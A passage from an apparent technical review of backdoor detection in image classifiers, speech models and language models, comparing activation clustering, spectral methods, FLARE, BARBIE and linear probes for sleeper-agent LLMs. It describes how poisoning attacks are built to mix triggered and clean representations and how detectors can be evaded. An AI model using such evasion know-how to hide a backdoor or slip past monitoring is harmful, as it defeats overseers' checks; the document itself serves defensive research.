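In an untargeted attack, neither the trigger nor the picture predicts the label. Unless the network memorises individual pictures, the best it can do is give all ten classes about the same score whenever it detects the trigger. Clean pictures rarely get such even scores, so triggered pictures should stand apart in the last hidden layer.

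### Plots of all classes, clusters within one

Hou and colleagues made t-SNE plots of 2,000 random training pictures, a tenth of them poisoned, at several depths of a ResNet-18. With BadNets, the poisoned pictures stood apart in the early and middle layers under both all-to-all and untargeted labelling, but the separation faded in the deeper layers for the all-to-all version. With an all-to-all warping attack, they saw little separation in most layers.

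The plots compare poisoned images with clean images of every label. In a classifier's deep layers, images group by label, and all-to-all poisoned images are spread over all ten groups. Each group could contain a gap between poisoned and clean images, such as between triggered 3s and real 4s, that is hard to see on a plot of the whole dataset.

Activation clustering does make the comparison within one label. Hou and colleagues also ran it, with 10% of the data poisoned. Some of their CIFAR-10 results follow, with accuracy measured before the defence and after retraining on the data it kept.

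| Attack | Labels | Poison found, activation clustering | Clean pictures flagged | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Poison found, FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | One target | 99.5% | 0% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 100% |
| BadNets | All-to-all | 0.04% | 10.0% | 92.7% | 82.8% | 100% |
| Blended | All-to-all | 0% | 10.0% | 93.1% | 83.8% | 99.6% |
| Warping | All-to-all | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% | 95.8% |
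| BadNets | Untargeted | 0.7% | 9.9% | 91.2% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Warping | Untargeted | 0.3% | 9.9% | 92.1% | 83.0% | 80.5% |

The fourth to sixth columns suggest that the poison is not hard to separate in the last hidden layer, although Hou and colleagues take the third column as evidence that it is. Ten per cent of the 45,000 clean pictures is 4,500, about the number in any one class. If poison had been mixed evenly with them, the flagged group would have contained about 500 poisoned pictures. It contained at most 2 in the all-to-all attacks and at most 33 in the untargeted ones. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 10 points in 13 of these 14 attacks, roughly what a network would lose if it could no longer recognise one class in ten.

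The simplest explanation is that activation clustering split the pictures under one label almost perfectly into clean and poisoned, then deleted the clean ones. If so, the all-to-all poison was separable in the last hidden layer, at least under that label, and the defence failed because it chose the wrong cluster. The figures give no evidence about the other nine labels. They also aren't entirely consistent. For a blended attack with one target label, activation clustering found none of the poison, yet the attack never worked on the retrained network.

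On this reading, the results are easier to reconcile with those of Chen and colleagues, who got nearly perfect clustering on MNIST when every digit class was poisoned with images from the one before. About 10% of each class was poisoned in both experiments. Chen and colleagues judged clusters by size or by reclassification, and either method should have picked out the 500 poisoned pictures rather than the 4,500 clean ones. The datasets probably also matter, since CIFAR-10 classes are more varied than handwritten digits.

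FLARE uses every hidden layer. In each feature map, the grid of activations that one filter produces, it finds the value that is least likely given the mean and variance stored for batch normalisation. It joins these values into one list to represent the picture. FLARE then shortens the lists and clusters the whole dataset at once by density. It flags whichever of the two main clusters holds together over the wider range of densities, on the assumption that pictures that share a trigger are tightly packed.

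The last few layers make detection harder because they separate the ten classes and split the clean pictures into several groups. FLARE therefore drops layers from the end, one at a time, until the clean pictures form a stable group. In one test, this step cut the share of clean pictures flagged from 20.2% to zero.

Across the all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, FLARE found 95.8% to 100% of the poisoned pictures and flagged at most 0.3% of the clean ones. After retraining, these attacks succeeded at most 7.3% of the time. The blended untargeted attack still succeeded 63.6% of the time, but its pattern also misled a network trained on clean data 69.6% of the time. FLARE's success shows that pictures with a trigger differ from clean pictures of all classes somewhere in the network, but it does not show whether they differ from clean pictures of the same label in the last hidden layer.

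### A speech model whose clusters follow gender

Natural variation can also hide a poisoned group when a network has several tasks. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied a model that answers questions about a recording, including what the speaker said and the speaker's gender, age and emotion. An audio encoder turns the sound into numbers, a small connector adapts them, and a language model writes the answer.

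Fortier and colleagues attacked one task at a time. They added a short sound to 5% or 7.5% of the recordings and changed their answers to a fixed one, such as "angry" for emotion or "female" for gender. With their default encoder, the four attacks succeeded 93.7% to 99.2% of the time.

They then applied activation clustering to the output of the audio encoder. For emotion and gender, they compared poisoned recordings with clean ones that had the same label. Transcription and age have no fixed classes, so they compared the poisoned recordings with a random set of clean recordings for transcription, and with recordings of speakers aged 18 to 32 for age, where the attacker's answer was 25.

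With two clusters, the method found the poison in none of the four tasks. In three of them, the clusters followed the speaker's gender instead. In the age attack, one cluster was 98% male and 35% poisoned. With four clusters, the method isolated the poison in one cluster in every task. So poisoned inputs did stand apart from clean ones, but the difference between male and female voices was larger. In the emotion task, another cluster consisted mostly of recordings of a single sentence, since the actors in that dataset all read the same twelve sentences.

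Fortier and colleagues chose four clusters by trial and error, which a defender who doesn't know the poison can't do. They add that cluster size and the silhouette score become unreliable guides as the number of clusters grows. SPECTRE's whitening is meant to discount wide natural variation and might do better here, but it assumes a single Gaussian cloud, and two distinct groups of voices are far from that.

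The most surprising case is the gender attack, whose poisoned recordings were men's voices labelled "female". Splitting the recordings with that label by gender would have found the poisoned ones, but k-means with two clusters didn't split them that way, although gender was the strongest division in the other three tasks. The poisoned encoder had evidently weakened the "male" features of the triggered voices, which is evidence against these voices keeping a strong trace of their source class.

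Fortier and colleagues also compared each recording with its triggered version, which a poisoned model answers differently. In a clean model the two representations were almost identical. In the poisoned encoders their cosine similarity was 0.62 for transcription and between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other tasks. A trigger can thus move a recording's representation a long way without putting it in a separate cluster.

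These results are for the encoder's output, which is computed well before the answer and used for all four tasks. A classifier's last hidden layer is used for only one task, so the same crowding may not occur there.

### Language models: which prompts to compare

A generative language model has no target class, because it answers with text. The closest equivalent of comparing triggered planes with real birds would be comparing prompts where the trigger causes some behaviour with prompts that lead to the same behaviour for another reason. Most studies instead compare prompts with and without the trigger. The model answers these differently, so its activations must differ somewhere, just as an image classifier's activations must differ between a plane with the trigger and the same plane without it.

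The best-known result comes from *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, published in 2024 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The company had trained "sleeper agents", models that write secure code when the prompt gives one year as the current date and code with security holes when it gives another. To detect the switch, the researchers gave the model a question such as whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. This gave them a direction in activation space without using the trigger or any insecure code. They then projected the activations at the end of each new prompt onto that direction.

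The AUROC, or AUC, is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random untriggered one, so guessing gives 0.5. With one pair of answers, the AUROC was 0.993. The method did not detect a signal in the same base model without a backdoor. In the backdoored model, the signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

Most of this evidence comes from coding questions, on which the model behaves differently with and without the trigger. The non-coding questions are closer to a comparison with matched outputs, because the model answers them normally whichever year the prompt gives. The detector did not separate the two versions of these questions. Anthropic's researchers conclude that the activations represent whether the model is about to misbehave, not merely whether the trigger is present.

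This resembles TaCT, in which a trigger changes the label for only one source class. The comparison made for image classifiers would also require prompts that lead the model to write insecure code without the trigger.

The separation between triggered and untriggered coding questions also peaked at a different depth, a little before the middle of the network. It was absent in the early layers and much weaker by the final layer. It may weaken because the final layer only has to predict the next word, and secure and insecure programs may well begin the same way.

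### How well the probes travel

Anthropic's researchers warned that the signal might be strong because of how they inserted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) similarly suggests that simple probes may have been enough because the sleeper agents were too simplistic a stand-in for real deception.

The probe did worse in a later test on other backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The AUROCs for telling triggered prompts from clean ones were between 0.40 and 0.67 for one version of the probe and between 0.53 and 0.74 for another.

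The test isn't a strict replication. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the probe as carried over unchanged from one backdoored model to the others, whereas the 2024 probes were fitted and tested on the same model. Several of their backdoors also have little to do with danger, such as one that reverses the model's judgement of whether a film review is positive. In another, the trigger is a password that makes the model answer normally, so the abnormal answers occur on prompts without the trigger. There is no obvious reason for a direction derived from questions about dangerous behaviour to fit these cases.

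Mahmoud and colleagues got better results with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. The best single feature in each model had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.87, though choosing the best of several probably inflates these figures. A classifier trained on one backdoor's features and applied to the others scored between 0.60 and 0.81.

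Separating triggered inputs from clean ones is much easier when a probe is trained on inputs labeled for the trigger. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a linear classifier on a late layer distinguished triggered from trigger-absent contexts with over 96% accuracy in three models. The contexts were matched in length, so length can't explain the result. But a language model's activations reflect the words in the prompt whether or not those words change its behavior, so such a classifier may detect the trigger's text rather than a backdoor.

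In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare two models on the same prompt, which avoids the need for a target class. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then flag prompts on which the two models' activations still differ.

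On a sleeper agent built by another group, triggered prompts scored 14.9 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses, which resemble the trigger but don't contain it, scored 6.1. For a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the figures were 204 and 3.7. The high scores are therefore mostly due to the trigger itself, but on the sleeper agent a good part of the increase also appeared in prompts that only resembled it. Haselhorst and colleagues regard this as useful, because near misses can lead a defender towards an unknown trigger. It also complicates the question of latent separability, since an unusual but harmless prompt could score highly just because the copy never saw anything like it.

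### When the main direction follows the answer

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* also tested whether a defender could detect a backdoor in language models that reason in hidden vectors. In one task, the model answers logic questions with "true" or "false", and the trigger makes it give the wrong answer. A spectral score had an AUC of 0.992 when the attack had only partly converged, but 0.587 at full neural collapse. By then, the top direction had come to follow the difference between the two clean classes.

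The covariance formula shows when this happens. Suppose that half the questions have each answer and that the centres of the two groups lie a distance $D$ apart. This adds a variance of $D^2/4$ along the line between them. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions carries the trigger, which shifts them by $\Delta$ at right angles to that line, the shift adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$. Leaving other variation aside, the top direction follows the trigger only if

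$$\|\Delta\| > \frac{D}{2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}} .$$

The shift has to exceed $D$ when half the questions are triggered, and $1.67D$ when a tenth are. As the attack converges, triggered questions move towards the wrong answer's cluster, so the remaining gap is likely to be small compared with $D$.

Tran and colleagues' original method avoids this problem by analysing one label at a time. A defender could do the same here by grouping the questions by the model's answer, since only two answers are possible. With free-text answers, there is no obvious way to group the questions.

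The study does not match triggered and clean questions by answer. Even so, a linear probe fitted with labels for which questions were triggered had an AUC of 1.0, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. This means every triggered question scored above every clean one, including clean ones that received the same answer, since both answers occur among the clean questions. The probe is therefore better evidence of latent separability than the spectral score, provided it was tested on questions it had not been fitted to.

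The paper also gives a proof that a working backdoor must be detectable, but the proof guarantees only a direction that separates at least one triggered question from at least one clean one. The two questions may have different answers, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the direction separates any others.

On a model with 3 billion parameters, the paper reports AUCs for three detectors that had no knowledge of the trigger: 0.001 for a score based on distance from a centre, 0.086 for k-means, and 0.47 for a score based on the output layer. Only the last is near chance, although the paper describes such methods that way. An AUC of 0.001 means that almost every triggered question scored below almost every clean one, so reversing the score would give 0.999. The triggered vectors must have lain closer to the centre than the clean ones, as some poisoned traffic signs probably did in Tan and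 Shokri's experiments. A defender would need at least a few triggered examples, or another reason to expect tight clusters, to know to reverse the score.

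## How separation is measured, and when the measures disagree

In language models that reason in hidden vectors, a spectral score barely separated triggered questions from clean ones, while a fitted linear probe separated them perfectly. Such measures often disagree because they use different information and detect different kinds of separation.

| Measure | What the researcher must know | What it can miss or overstate |
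|---|---|---|
| Silhouette of clusters found blindly | Nothing about the poison | Describes whatever split k-means found, which may have nothing to do with the trigger |
| Silhouette of the true groups | Which samples are poisoned | Misses a gap along one of many directions |
| Overlap or AUC of an outlier score | Which samples are poisoned, to judge the score | Misses gaps that the score doesn't look for |
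| Fitted linear boundary | Which samples are poisoned | Misses poison surrounded by clean samples, and can divide groups that don't differ |
| Distance between distributions | Which samples are poisoned, and the distance between two clean sets | A distance of 1 is a wide gap if the groups have a spread of 0.1 and a negligible one if their spread is 10 |
| Two-dimensional plot | Which samples are poisoned, to colour them | Misses gaps in the other dimensions and gives no number |

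### Two kinds of silhouette

Chen and colleagues computed silhouettes for clusters that k-means found. Qi and colleagues computed theirs for the true groups of poisoned and clean samples, as their appendix explains, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable. For example, k-means splits the points 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in the middle, and that split has a silhouette of 0.51 even though the points are evenly spaced. If the points at 2, 4 and 6 are poisoned, the true groups have a silhouette of −0.20.

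When the researcher uses the true labels, thoroughly mixed groups have a silhouette score of about zero or below. The patch attack that Qi and colleagues designed to mix triggered and clean inputs scores 0.09, which suggests almost complete mixing, but groups that are easy to separate can get the same score. Suppose both groups vary equally in all 64 directions, with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 5 apart. Two samples from the same group are typically √128 = 11.3 apart, and two from different groups √153 = 12.4, which gives a silhouette of about 0.09. A flat boundary halfway between the centres would still misplace only 0.6% of each group.

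In 512 dimensions the same gap gives a silhouette of 0.01. Real representations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effect is weaker in practice, but silhouettes are still hard to compare between networks whose last hidden layers differ in size. *TED++* (2025) attributes a nearest-neighbour detector's failure on attacks designed to mix poisoned points with clean ones to a similar effect. Once distances become nearly equal, poisoned points that lie off a class's surface can be counted among its neighbours.

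A class's silhouette score is the average over its samples, so the poisoned samples have little effect on it in Qi and colleagues' main tests, where they make up about 3% of the target class. If the clean samples averaged 0.1 and the poisoned ones 0.9, the class would score about 0.12.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, measured separation by tracing how each training sample influences the network's weights. Silhouettes based on this influence were on average 122% higher than those based on the representations. This average is hard to interpret, because a rise from 0.05 to 0.11 and one from 0.4 to 0.89 are both about 120%. And poisoned samples could have an unusual influence on the weights while lying among clean ones in the last hidden layer.

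### Six attacks and four detectors

Qi and colleagues tested four detectors on six established attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned samples. The table shows the share of poisoned samples that each detector removed, with the attacks ordered by silhouette score.

| Attack | Silhouette, true groups | Activation clustering | SCAn | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.26 | 0% | 0% | 53.8% | 96.4% |
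| TaCT | 0.29 | 33.1% | 100% | 62.9% | 100% |
| Invisible trigger, different for each picture | 0.39 | 0% | 91.8% | 63.5% | 100% |
| Altered pictures with correct labels | 0.40 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Generated trigger, different for each picture | 0.44 | 30.6% | 62.9% | 87.8% | 99.8% |
| BadNets | 0.47 | 100% | 99.1% | 98.0% | 100% |

SPECTRE's 96.4% result shows that the blended attack's poisoned samples had not mixed with the target class, though someone who ran only activation clustering and SCAn would have concluded that they had. A detector's failure may therefore come from its own rules rather than from the absence of a gap.

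In this test, activation clustering deleted any cluster that held less than 35% of its class. It deleted nothing on the blended attack, so k-means must have put at least 35% of each class in each cluster. The poison was only 3% of its class, so it can't have had a cluster to itself. K-means evidently split the clean pictures, so the trigger was not the widest division in the class. This doesn't show how far the poison lay from the clean pictures. SCAn also deleted nothing, so it flagged no class as a mixture.

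Spectral signatures deleted 225 samples per class. Deleting that many at random would have caught about 4% of the poison. Its removal rates rise with the silhouettes, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but for SCAn the correlation is only 0.20. This is probably because the silhouette and the spectral score both use ordinary distances, whereas SCAn first rescales the space by the normal variation of clean images. SPECTRE also rescales, but its results are too close to 100% to compare. These correlations are based on only six attacks, and the figures in a table row may not all describe the same network, because Qi and colleagues reported the better of each detector's results with and without data augmentation.

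With the poison doubled to 300 samples, activation clustering, like SCAn, caught most of the poison in the blended attack (85.3%, up from none), but it also removed 16.1% of the clean data. Spectral signatures caught less of the invisible-trigger poison than before, 19.3% instead of 63.5%. On traffic signs, activation clustering removed 84.8% of the blended poison and SPECTRE removed none, the reverse of their results on CIFAR-10.

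Attack success after filtering is an even less direct measure of separation. With the invisible trigger, spectral signatures missed about 55 poisoned samples, and the attack succeeded 1.1% of the time on the retrained network. With the generated trigger, it missed only about 18, but the attack succeeded 72.4% of the time.

An AUC doesn't require choosing a cut-off, but it can make a score look more useful than it is when poison is rare. Suppose an outlier score is normally distributed among both clean and poisoned samples, with equal spread and an AUC of 0.95. If a defender deletes the 225 highest-scoring samples from a class with 5,000 clean and 150 poisoned ones, about 97 of the poisoned samples will be deleted and 53 will stay in the training set.

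### A boundary that can fit anything

Separating triggered inputs from clean ones with a flat boundary may not show a real gap, even when the boundary is fitted with full knowledge of which inputs are poisoned. Such a boundary doesn't depend on a detector's rules, but in $d$ dimensions it can divide almost any set of $d+1$ points, however they are labeled.

With more points it can fail. If opposite corners of a square share a label, for example, no straight line separates the labels. To see why $d+1$ points cause no such trouble, look for weights $w$ and an offset $c$ that satisfy

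$$w\cdot x_i + c = y_i$$

for every sample $x_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for samples labelled poisoned and −1 for the others. There is one equation per sample and there are $d+1$ unknowns. With at most $d+1$ samples and no coincidental alignments among them, a solution exists for any labels.

Suppose a researcher records a layer of 4,096 numbers for 150 triggered and 150 clean inputs. Fitting a linear boundary means solving 300 equations in 4,097 unknowns, so some boundary classifies all 300 inputs correctly, even if the trigger has no effect on the layer or the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the solution with the smallest weights puts the two groups about seven standard deviations apart, a margin that would look convincing. When the trigger has no effect or the labels are random, that boundary would still classify new inputs correctly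 only half the time.

Even with random labels, a linear boundary is more likely than not to separate the two groups for up to $2(d+1)$ samples, where $d$ is the number of values in each representation. Hayase and colleagues' representations had 4,096 values, which puts the limit at 8,194 samples, more than a whole CIFAR-10 class. They plotted poisoned and clean samples in the plane that best separated them, and unless they shortened the representations first, fitting alone could have produced much of the gap in that plot. Their blind detection results are better evidence, since SPECTRE wasn't given labels for which samples were poisoned. The danger is smaller for Qi and colleagues' boundary, which had 64 weights for about 5,000 samples, though they don't mention testing it on samples left out of the fit.

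A probe's results are therefore evidence only on held-out samples, and accuracy is a misleading way to report them. In a class with 150 poisoned and 5,000 clean samples, a probe that labels everything clean is 97% accurate. The shares of poisoned and clean held-out samples that the probe flags are more informative. Even a good result may not be due to the trigger. If the poisoned images are all planes and the clean ones are birds, a probe can succeed by telling planes from birds. Testing it on planes without the trigger would show whether it does.

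Poisoned points can also be distinct from clean ones even when no flat boundary separates them. If they form a tight clump in the middle of the clean points, as in the contrastive networks of Li, Pang and colleagues, a search for dense regions may find them when a linear probe does not.

### Measuring influence on the output

In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) object to clustering and distance scores because an attacker can move triggered and clean representations closer together. They instead measure how strongly a representation controls the output. They mix a representation $v_b$ that the network labels $b$ with another, $v_k$, that it labels $k$, as $(1-\beta)v_b + \beta v_k$. The relative competition score, $\mathrm{RCS}_{b\to k}$, is the smallest $\beta$ at which the network labels the mixture $k$. A high score means that $v_b$ dominates.

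If the rest of the network is linear, the score follows from the margins in the earlier examples. For a bird with "bird" 4 points ahead and an ordinary plane with "plane" 4 points ahead, the score is 0.5. For a triggered plane that overshoots, with "bird" 26 points ahead, and the same ordinary plane, the score is 26/30, or 0.87. If conflicting labels have kept the trigger weak and "bird" is only 3 points ahead, the score is 3/7, or 0.43.

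In backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found average scores both above and below the 0.52 and 0.44 they highlight for a clean network. The target class averaged 0.65 for a patch that works on every class, 0.35 for the patch attack built to mix, and 0.17 for triggers that differ from picture to picture. In an attack limited to one source class, the source class itself averaged only 0.32. Both unusually high and unusually low scores therefore count as suspicious.

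These measurements used triggered pictures, which a defender who has only the network doesn't possess. BARBIE constructs representations instead.

1. For each label, search for a vector that the later layers assign to that label as confidently as possible.
2. Search for another such vector with an added term that pushes the other labels down. This is meant to bring out features that only the backdoor uses.
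3. Compute the score for every ordered pair of labels, 90 pairs for ten classes.
4. Summarise the scores by their averages, differences, spread and shape.
5. Compare the summaries with their ranges in known clean networks, widened somewhat, and flag a network that falls outside.

Step 5 judges the whole network, not individual samples, by comparing it with other networks. This avoids a problem that Yang, Miller and Kesidis describe in detectors that look for an outlier among a network's own classes, where some clean classes are naturally so easy to recognise that they look like outliers. But the comparison requires clean networks, and in the main tests Zhang and colleagues used 60 (30% of 200) with the same architecture and training data as the suspects.

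BARBIE was tested on 200 backdoored networks for each attack on each of four datasets. It caught at least 99.6% of the networks with either of the two attacks built to mix triggered inputs with clean ones, and it flagged between 0.3% and 3.7% of clean networks. Its lowest detection rate in the main tests was 84.0%, for a blended trigger limited to one source class on CIFAR-10. ABS, an older detector that looks for single neurons with abnormal effects, caught at least 94.7% of the networks with the patch version of the mixing attacks, but only 35.0% of those with the blended version on ImageNette.

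The results depend on a constant that sets the strength of the added term in step 2. BARBIE caught 41.3% of backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 with the constant at zero and 96.8% at the chosen value. Zhang and colleagues used that value on all four datasets but adjusted two other constants for each dataset. If they chose the values using the same networks they tested, the detection rates are somewhat inflated.

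They also designed two attacks to evade the method. One penalises the distance between triggered representations and clean ones from the target class, and the other spreads the triggered representations out. BARBIE detected at least 99.7% of these networks. But both attacks target distances and clusters, which the new score was designed not to depend on, and neither penalises unusual competition scores. An attacker who controls training could add such a penalty, much as Tan and Shokri trained against a discriminator. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how far apart the triggered and clean groups were after these attacks, so the tests don't establish that BARBIE works once the gap has closed.

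Another of their experiments, which used two attacks on encoders trained without labels, suggests that mixing does hurt detection. When the attack had no penalty on the distance between the distributions of triggered and clean representations, BARBIE caught 97.8% and 99.0% of the networks on two tasks. When the attack reduced that distance, BARBIE caught 74.4% and 86.0%. Detection also weakened when the clean reference networks were trained on a different dataset. It averaged 78.7% for CIFAR-10 networks compared with networks trained on pictures of clothing, and was 50% for a blended trigger.

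BARBIE succeeds against attacks built to mix triggered inputs with clean ones, but the inputs could still be completely mixed in the last hidden layer, because Zhang and colleagues compute its scores about halfway through the network. They found that middle layers usually worked best and suggest that late layers mix the representation with information about the label. Only a linear step follows the last hidden layer, so a BARBIE score computed there would depend only on the class scores. A gap between triggered and clean inputs in directions the linear step ignores would not affect it.

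### The same attack, trained again

All these measures describe one trained network, and training the same network again on the same data can give a different result. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used rotation as the trigger in *Just Rotate it*, so that a rotated stop sign is labelled a speed limit. They plotted the representations of the target class along its main directions for networks that differed only in their random seed. On both traffic signs and faces, the poisoned samples stood apart with one seed but not with another.

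The detectors' results varied as much between runs. On traffic signs, activation clustering removed over 98% of the poison in four runs and none in the fifth. The text gives this result for signs turned by 90 degrees, but it fits the published average for 45 degrees (79.8%), not the one for 90 (59.5%). On faces turned by 90 degrees, spectral signatures found no poison in three of five runs. The average was 40%, so it must have found all of it in the other two.

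Small differences in the gap between runs can be enough to produce such all-or-nothing results. If the largest natural variance is 100 and the shift adds 110 at right angles to it, the spectral method uses the direction of the shift, but it uses a different direction if the shift adds only 90. These differences can also determine whether the gap appears in a plot of the two leading directions.

Wu and colleagues attribute the variation to initialisation, the random weights from which training starts. That explanation may be too narrow for the face networks, which began from the same pretrained weights, presumably apart from a new final layer. A seed usually also fixes the order in which the network sees the pictures. The poisoned group was also tiny, with ten faces among 10,000 (0.1%).

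An average over a few such runs can mislead. Activation clustering's 33.3% on the correctly labelled attack in Qi and colleagues' table may mean one success and two failures, as with TaCT. The zeros in that table represent at most three failures in three runs, which is compatible at the usual 95% level with a method that succeeds up to 71% of the time. For two successes in five runs, the range is 5% to 85%.

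### What a claim of separation should state

Anyone reporting whether triggered and clean inputs separate should name the layer and the groups compared. The clean group may be members of the target class, images from every class, or the same images without the trigger, and each comparison measures something different. The report should also include the number of samples in each group and the network's attack success rate. If the network has not learned the trigger, there is little reason to expect separation.

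A measure that uses the true labels needs a control. One can mark 150 random clean samples as "poisoned", repeat the whole calculation, including any fitting, and do this many times. The results show what values the measure gives in that layer, with that many samples, when there is no gap. Doan and colleagues did something similar when they measured the distance between two random sets of clean pictures. For a detector, the report should give the clean samples it removed and the class or cluster it chose, because these show whether it missed the gap or picked the wrong side of it. Results for both the measure and the detector should be reported for each run.

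For the blended attack, Qi and colleagues report the layer, the sample counts, the silhouette score of the true groups, and averages over three seeds. They don't report results for each seed, the silhouette score of randomly marked clean samples, or how well a boundary performs on samples left out of the fit.
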